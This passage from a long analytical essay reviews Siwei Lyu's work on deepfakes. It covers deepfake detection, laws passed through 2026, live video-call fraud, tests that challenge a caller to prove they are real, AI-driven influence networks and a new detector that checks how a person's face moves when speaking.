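Lyu also doubts the value of labelling known fakes. He writes that curiosity draws users to watch a video labelled as a deepfake, so the label can increase its spread. He credits this finding to a 2022 study, but the entry in his reference list is a paper on tracing face-swap models, so the claim rests on his account. It is plausible, and if true it would matter for platforms, which have to choose between labelling a fake, showing it to fewer people and removing it.

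The "detection dilemma" is that forgers can study an open-source detector and adjust their fakes until it stops flagging them. Lyu writes that researchers need better ways to share such tools that preserve the benefit to users and reduce abuse, but he does not say what those would be. The dilemma also applies to his own DeepFake-o-meter. Closing its code would hinder some forgers, but it would also prevent outside researchers from examining how it produces its scores.

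Lyu says that exposing deepfakes is less profitable than making them and has produced few commercial successes. He wants market forces to support a sustainable forensic service, but a company that sells detection has a reason to keep its methods secret.

### What Lyu recommends on law

Much of the position paper's discussion of law is descriptive. Lyu mentions bills in Congress, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the policies of Twitter and TikTok, but does not argue for any of them in detail.

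He also imagines a rule requiring computer chips to run only generative models that watermark their output. Older models without watermarks would stop working, he writes, and all AI-generated content would be identifiable. He presents this as a hypothetical and does not recommend it. The rule would be very hard to implement, because a chip performs arithmetic and would need some way to detect that a calculation belongs to a generative model. Chips that people already own would presumably keep running the old models.

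Lyu wants policy to distinguish more precisely between innocent and malicious uses of synthetic media, and he warns that banning or restricting the technology "may lead to unwanted side effects". He makes an exception for extreme misuse, such as pornographic video made to defame a specific person. This is close to his 2019 advice to regulate the act rather than the tool.

That September, he went further before a panel of New York State lawmakers. Nealon (2024) reports in *Lyu calls for regulations for generative AI* that he said AI companies should build more safeguards into their products, including tools for verifying authenticity. He wanted social media companies to use stronger filters to detect and label deepfakes, which he had not asked for in his written testimony to Congress in 2019. He also wanted the justice system to hold people who create harmful fakes accountable, and he called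 for more public money for research and education. Nealon does not report whether Lyu wanted the law to compel the companies to act or hoped they would do so voluntarily.

Lyu has said little in public about non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or AI-made, that are created or shared without their consent. The position paper includes only one example and a note on the Reddit origin of deepfakes. His fullest remark was in the New York testimony, where he said that deepfake pornography and other malicious content can ruin reputations, cause psychological trauma and even normalise domestic abuse.

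The subject deserved more space, because most of his remedies only help viewers recognize fakes. A woman whose classmates share an AI-made nude picture of her is harmed even if everyone knows it is fake, so a label or watermark does not prevent the harm.

### The law in late 2026

Lawmakers have since gone furthest in the area Lyu treated as an exception. The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law on May 19, 2025. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law makes publishing intimate images a crime in certain circumstances and places duties on platforms, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces. The FTC (2026) reports that since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to let people request the removal of intimate images shared without their consent. A platform must remove the image and any identical copies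 it knows about within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act covers both real and AI-made images, so a victim does not have to prove which kind an image is, and the platform does not need a deepfake detector. But the Act works only after publication, which Lyu identified as a weakness of detection. The victim has to find the image first, and a slightly altered version may not fall under the rule on identical copies.

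Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It then sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), available by September, explains how victims can report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit.

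Other lawmakers have targeted the tools. The European Parliament approved a ban on nudifying systems in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The ban takes effect in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act* page). Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". That is one critic's opinion, but overbreadth is the kind of side effect Lyu warned about, and it has come up in the case where he was most willing to accept a ban.

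State laws on election deepfakes have had more trouble. Many apply only in a set period before a vote, typically 60 to 120 days, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. California passed two in 2024. AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. Political humorists challenged it, and the same judge struck it down later that month in *Kohls v Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). California appealed, and the Montana First Amendment Society was among the groups that filed a brief against the state in March 2026.

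Lyu advises regulating the act, but AB 2839 did regulate an act, the knowing distribution of deceptive content, and the judge still found that it violated the First Amendment. His other recommendation, to distinguish more precisely between innocent and malicious use, comes closer to addressing the difficulty, although he never says where he would draw the line for political parody.

Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law fared better, at least for a time. In February 2026, a federal appeals court left it in force while a lawsuit continued, mainly because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. X Corp. has challenged the law separately (Moreno's *Minnesota's Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes*,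 2025).

The European Union has relied more on disclosure. Under its AI Act, companies that provide generative systems must add machine-readable marks to their output, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers. These duties began on August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market have until December 2 to meet the marking requirement, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

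Under the EU's transparency rules, which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* (2026), a deepfake needs a label even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone, though the rule is lighter for artistic work. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Providers who sign it agree to combine at least two kinds of mark for most content, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that the watermark may survive if someone strips the metadata. They must also offer a way to check for their marks, in principle free of charge. This brings back the detection dilemma, because forgers can use the same checker to find out whether they have managed to remove a watermark.

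Platforms have begun to label content themselves. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that YouTube now labels AI videos automatically. Lyu asked social media companies for roughly this in New York. If the labels depend on marks added by AI tools, they will miss fakes from tools that add none, and if they depend on detectors, they will also be applied to some genuine videos. The EU code makes detecting AI content without relying on marks optional for now because, as Paul, Weiss explain, the available forensic tools do not yet meet the Act's quality requirements.

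## 2025–2026: fraud, live impersonation and fake voters

Deepfakes kept improving while officials worked out how to label them. In December 2025, Lyu reviewed the year for The Conversation in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, which Fortune reprinted as *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025). He argues that on low-resolution video calls and social media, ordinary viewers, and sometimes institutions, can no longer tell synthetic media from real recordings.

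The first of Lyu's three technical reasons is that newer video models represent a person's identity separately from their movement, so they can apply one movement to many faces or many movements to one face. The face stays stable from frame to frame, without the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that used to reveal fakes. In 2019, his lab relied on traces of warping to detect fakes, and he said fakers could not easily fix them.

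The second is that a few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice convincingly, including its rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing. Lyu says voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". In 2024 he was still telling people to listen for breaths to help them spot a fake voice.

The third is that consumer tools take almost no skill to use. Someone describes an idea, a chatbot such as ChatGPT drafts the script, and a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3 produces the clip. An AI agent can run the whole process. Lyu's lab had used several programs for the Josh Allen press conference.

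Lyu forecast that in 2026 programs would generate entire video-call participants who respond live, and scammers would replace fixed videos with avatars that react to the victim. He expected these systems to learn how a particular person moves and speaks as well as how they look.

### Away from human judgment

In his 2024 position paper, Lyu argued that an alert person could spot a fake given enough time and context. He now writes that the main defence "will shift away from human judgment" to signed provenance records, such as C2PA's, and to forensic tools such as his own DeepFake-o-meter. Easy-to-use tools now make fakes that survive a longer look, so the low, flat part on the left of his cost curve extends much further to the right.

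Lyu still sees some role for human judgment. In January 2026 he told NBC News that "common awareness and common sense are the most important protection measures we have", according to the University at Buffalo's *AI is intensifying a 'collapse' of trust online, experts say* (2026). This seems to conflict with an essay he had published only weeks earlier, but he was probably thinking of a different task. He told NBC that often nothing is wrong with the media itself, but someone untrustworthy has posted it or put it in the wrong context. People can still ask who sent a video and why, even if they can no longer find flaws in it.

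The tools he recommends also fit his forecast poorly. The DeepFake-o-meter works on uploaded files, so it can't help someone who has to decide during a call whether the caller is real.

### The essay's numbers

Lyu cites an estimate by the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, with annual growth "nearing 900%". The growth rate does not match the totals. A sixteenfold rise over two years means quadrupling each year on average, an increase of 300%. Growth of 900% a year would have produced 50 million deepfakes by 2025.

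DeepStrike did not produce the estimate either. Its *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), in a November 2026 update, attributes both totals to the UK government and puts the growth at about fourfold a year. The government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* repeated the totals in February 2026 without explaining how they were reached. The 8 million was probably a forecast, since the IET's *UK government to crack down on deepfakes with world first detection framework* calls it "projected" and Lyu cited it before 2025 had ended. The University at Buffalo's spring 2026 magazine version of the essay still carries the 900% figure.

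Deepfakes have very probably multiplied, but nobody has a reliable count, and the number of files is a poor measure of harm. Khalil cites a dataset for the first half of 2026 that links 3.46 million synthetic files to 821 attacks, with much of the total coming from a single tool. In 137 of those attacks, the material was non-consensual intimate imagery, which Lyu does not mention in his essay.

Lyu also writes that "some major retailers" report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. The figure probably comes from Axios' *Deepfakes flood retailers ahead of peak holiday shopping* (2025), published a month earlier, which gives it for one large retailer. It came from Pindrop, a security firm that sells deepfake detection and had analysed the Biden robocall. Lyu may have taken the plural from another source, since the law firm Fisher Phillips also writes of "some large chains" in *The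 top 7 AI-generated retail scams you need to worry about*.

Axios also heard a recording of one such call. The voice was patchy and a bit robotic, and it ignored some of the agent's questions. But the bot had a real order number, the customer's name and the last four digits of their phone number, and the agent processed the refund. Lyu attributes the retail calls to convincing voice clones, but this one succeeded with accurate customer data and a voice that still sounded artificial.

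### From cloned voices to live video calls

In the position paper, Lyu illustrates voice fraud with a 2019 scam, writing that someone impersonated the chief executive of a UK company. In other accounts, the chief executive was the victim, and approved a transfer of $243,000 to a caller who sounded like an associate at the parent company.

In March 2024, Lyu warned the BBC that "not far in the future" someone on a Zoom call might think they were talking to him when they were talking to a virtual version (University at Buffalo's *Tackling deepfakes 'has turned into an arms race'* (2024)). CNN had already reported in February that a finance worker sent $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

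Software for live face swaps was even older. In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) describe running a free program called DeepFaceLive in a Zoom meeting. It replaces the face of the person at the webcam with someone else's and sends the result to Zoom through a virtual camera, which Zoom treats like a real one. So part of Lyu's forecast for 2026 had been possible for at least three years. The newer part was a program that generates a caller's face, voice and mannerisms together, with nobody at the webcam.

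In early 2026, Lyu told Scripps News (*As AI improves, real-time deepfakes pose growing risks*) that anyone could find apps for live impersonation online, and that one picture might be enough to animate a person. He expected triple-checking a caller's identity to become normal. But he said the fakes were not yet undetectable, and he suggested asking the caller to cover part of their face with a hand, though he said developers would probably fix that weakness.

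### Testing the caller

The hand test is an active check, which makes the caller do something the deepfake software must reproduce immediately. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested several such requests on six volunteers in 108 live sessions. A third of the sessions were genuine, a third used DeepFaceLive and a third used FaceFusion, another face-swap program. An existing detector that had not been trained on either program scored the video. The table gives the detector's area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

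| Request | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two requests combined | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Averaging each session's score over all its requests worked much better than asking the caller to hold still, and raised the overall figure from 0.878 to 0.988. But against FaceFusion, covering the face did worse than doing nothing. FaceFusion was using a mask that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, so a hand can look natural. Firc and colleagues did not repeat the test with the mask off, so they can't be sure it explains the result, but the mask is the kind of fix Lyu had predicted. The differences between single requests are uncertain with only six volunteers, and a person watching the call might notice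 things the detector misses.

Fakes also took longer to complete the requests, with a median of 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 for real callers. The complete system, which combined several signals, wrongly rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, an error rate that would lead a bank to turn away many honest customers.

Another kind of check uses light from the caller's own screen. Guo and colleagues describe a method by Candice Gerstner and Hany Farid in which a program varies the screen's lighting pattern and looks for the same variation on the caller's face. A real face reflects the variation, but the face-swap software of the time did not adapt well enough to copy it. Room lighting and makeup can interfere with the check.

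Lyu's lab looked for the reflection in the eyes instead:

1. The host briefly shows a simple shape, such as a diamond on a white background, on the shared screen.
2. The program captures the caller's face and isolates each iris.
3. It searches the iris for the shape at several sizes.
4. If nothing matches well, the program flags the caller as a possible deepfake.

In recordings of two people, the real eyes showed the shapes, and the match in the deepfakes was close to zero. The main difficulty is that the reflection is small. Guo and colleagues calculate that it covers about 256 pixels, or 16 by 16, for a caller 30 centimetres from a laptop. Firc's volunteers sat 50 to 70 centimetres away, and at 60 centimetres the same formula would give about four by four pixels, which is hardly enough to show a shape.

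A forger who can predict the shape could also add it to the fake eyes. Guo and colleagues suggest changing the shape each time, perhaps by displaying the date and time of the meeting, but text would be hard to read at 16 pixels across. Their unoptimised program took four seconds per frame.

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) estimates where on the screen the caller is looking, because people's gaze in conversation follows patterns that live deepfakes do not copy. All of these checks may stop working as deepfake software improves, unlike Lyu's older advice to hang up and call the person back.

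### What the fraud figures show

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.877 billion reported in total (SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026)). The FBI released the 2025 figures in April, so comparable figures for 2026 are unlikely before spring 2027.

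iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses. That leaves about $260 million for everything else, including AI impersonations of relatives and executives. Some investment scams use deepfakes, usually of celebrities or other public figures, but the AI category also covers fake profiles and identity documents. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP.

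The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they realise that a scammer used it, and fewer will realise this as clones improve. The figures show that AI fraud is already costly, but not how much of it depends on the realistic live fakes Lyu describes.

Lyu asked the New York State Assembly for limits on how much personal data companies collect, independent audits of AI systems, reliable detection tools and more public education (University at Buffalo's *Prof. Siwei Lyu Warns Lawmakers About AI Scams and Data Misuse*). He argued that scammers can turn carelessly collected pictures and voice recordings into deepfakes. Limits on data collection would do little to prevent that if a few seconds of audio are enough, because most people have posted that much themselves. They might do more against calls like the one Axios heard, where the customer's details mattered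 more than the voice.

### Invented New Yorkers and stolen faces

In November 2025, accounts called "Citizens Against Mamdani" posted AI-generated videos of fictitious New Yorkers criticising Zohran Mamdani, the city's mayor-elect. The videos ran on Instagram, TikTok and X and drew substantial engagement, although some carried a visible Sora watermark, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1425* (2026). The earliest post its editors could verify was from November 5, after the vote, so there is no evidence that the campaign affected the result.

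Lyu told Fast Company that deepfakes "can now impersonate the public itself" (University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Examines How Deepfakes Are Shaping Politics*). His earlier warnings had mostly concerned fakes of candidates, who can deny them. When a voter is invented, there is nobody to issue a denial, and a reporter who finds no trace of a supposed New Yorker can't easily prove that the person doesn't exist. Campaigns have long been able to hire actors to pose as voters, but AI lets them produce a crowd for very little money.

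A larger operation followed a year later. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted 3,201 videos between August 7 and November 4, 2026, mostly about Canada and its trade war with the United States. The videos had 22.1 million plays, and the network's output grew from two videos a day to 108 over that period.

The operators copied footage of real online creators, added an AI voice and redrew the mouth to match, which is the lip syncing Lyu described to Congress in 2019. One account took 21 seconds of an American creator talking about dating and looped them, forward and backward, into a 200-second video about Canada's economy and Alberta's referendum. A second account made the same man say in one video that Canada's economy was collapsing and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States.

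Steel reports that TikTok labelled only 4% of the videos built on creators' footage as AI-generated, and that the network did not disclose the use of AI in any of its videos. The researchers found the accounts by following repeated formats, captions and typos, which supports Camille François's argument at the 2019 hearing that researchers need to study how messages spread. Visual evidence became useful once the original footage had been found, because comparing it with the fakes confirmed how they were made. The hair and eyes matched closely, but the mouth did not.

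The network's influence is less clear. The play counts don't show how many people watched, and 5.1 million of the plays came from a single fabricated story about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump. Steel does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The posting times suggest operators outside North America, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, but their purpose is unknown.

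### A detector that learns how someone talks

Detection has also improved since Lyu's essay. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a face moves the way that person's face does when speaking, and ignores flaws in the picture.

Their program first learned from 445 hours of real video how faces generally move with speech. It describes each moment of expression and jaw movement with 53 numbers. During training, it adds random noise to these numbers and learns to work out, with the help of the soundtrack, what noise it added. The researchers then adapt the program to one person using about a minute or more of genuine footage. To check a suspicious video, the program attempts the same task twice and compares the errors:

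score = error with the person's own habits ÷ error with general habits

Knowing the person's habits should help prediction more when the video is real than when someone else's movements are behind the face, so a real video gets a low score. Dividing the two errors matters because some speech is harder to predict no matter who is talking.

The program achieved an area under the curve of 94.44% on Sora 2 fakes. Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos* wrongly describes this as correctly identifying almost 95% of the manipulated videos. The figure means that, given one real and one fake clip of the same person, the program rates the fake as more suspicious about 94% of the time. The share of fakes it catches depends on the threshold the user sets.

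The test was also small, with 36 real and 36 fake clips of three people. The program scored 100% for one person and under 85% for another. The institute said earlier detectors were barely better than a coin toss. That is true of many, and some did much worse, but an older method, ID-Reveal, reached 81%, according to the full results in the conference supplement to *ExposeAnyone* (2026). Like the program, ID-Reveal compares a video with genuine footage of the person. This suggests that such footage can help, though another method that uses it scored only 53%.

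The evidence is stronger on four older collections of deepfakes, where the new detector averaged 95.22% and the best earlier one 91%. Severe video compression, which Lyu had called a major problem for detectors, lowered the new detector's score by only two points, while a leading rival lost almost 37 points. That is real progress, especially since Khalil cites a test in which open-source video detectors scored about half as well as usual on fakes that circulated in 2024.

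The detector would suit a newsroom checking a video of a well-known politician. It could not have checked the invented New Yorkers, because no genuine footage of them exists. It is also too slow for a live call, taking about 46 seconds to process an eight-second clip on a powerful graphics processor. And it works only while generators copy faces better than habits. Lyu predicts that they will come to copy habits too, and this cue would then stop working, as the blinking cue did.
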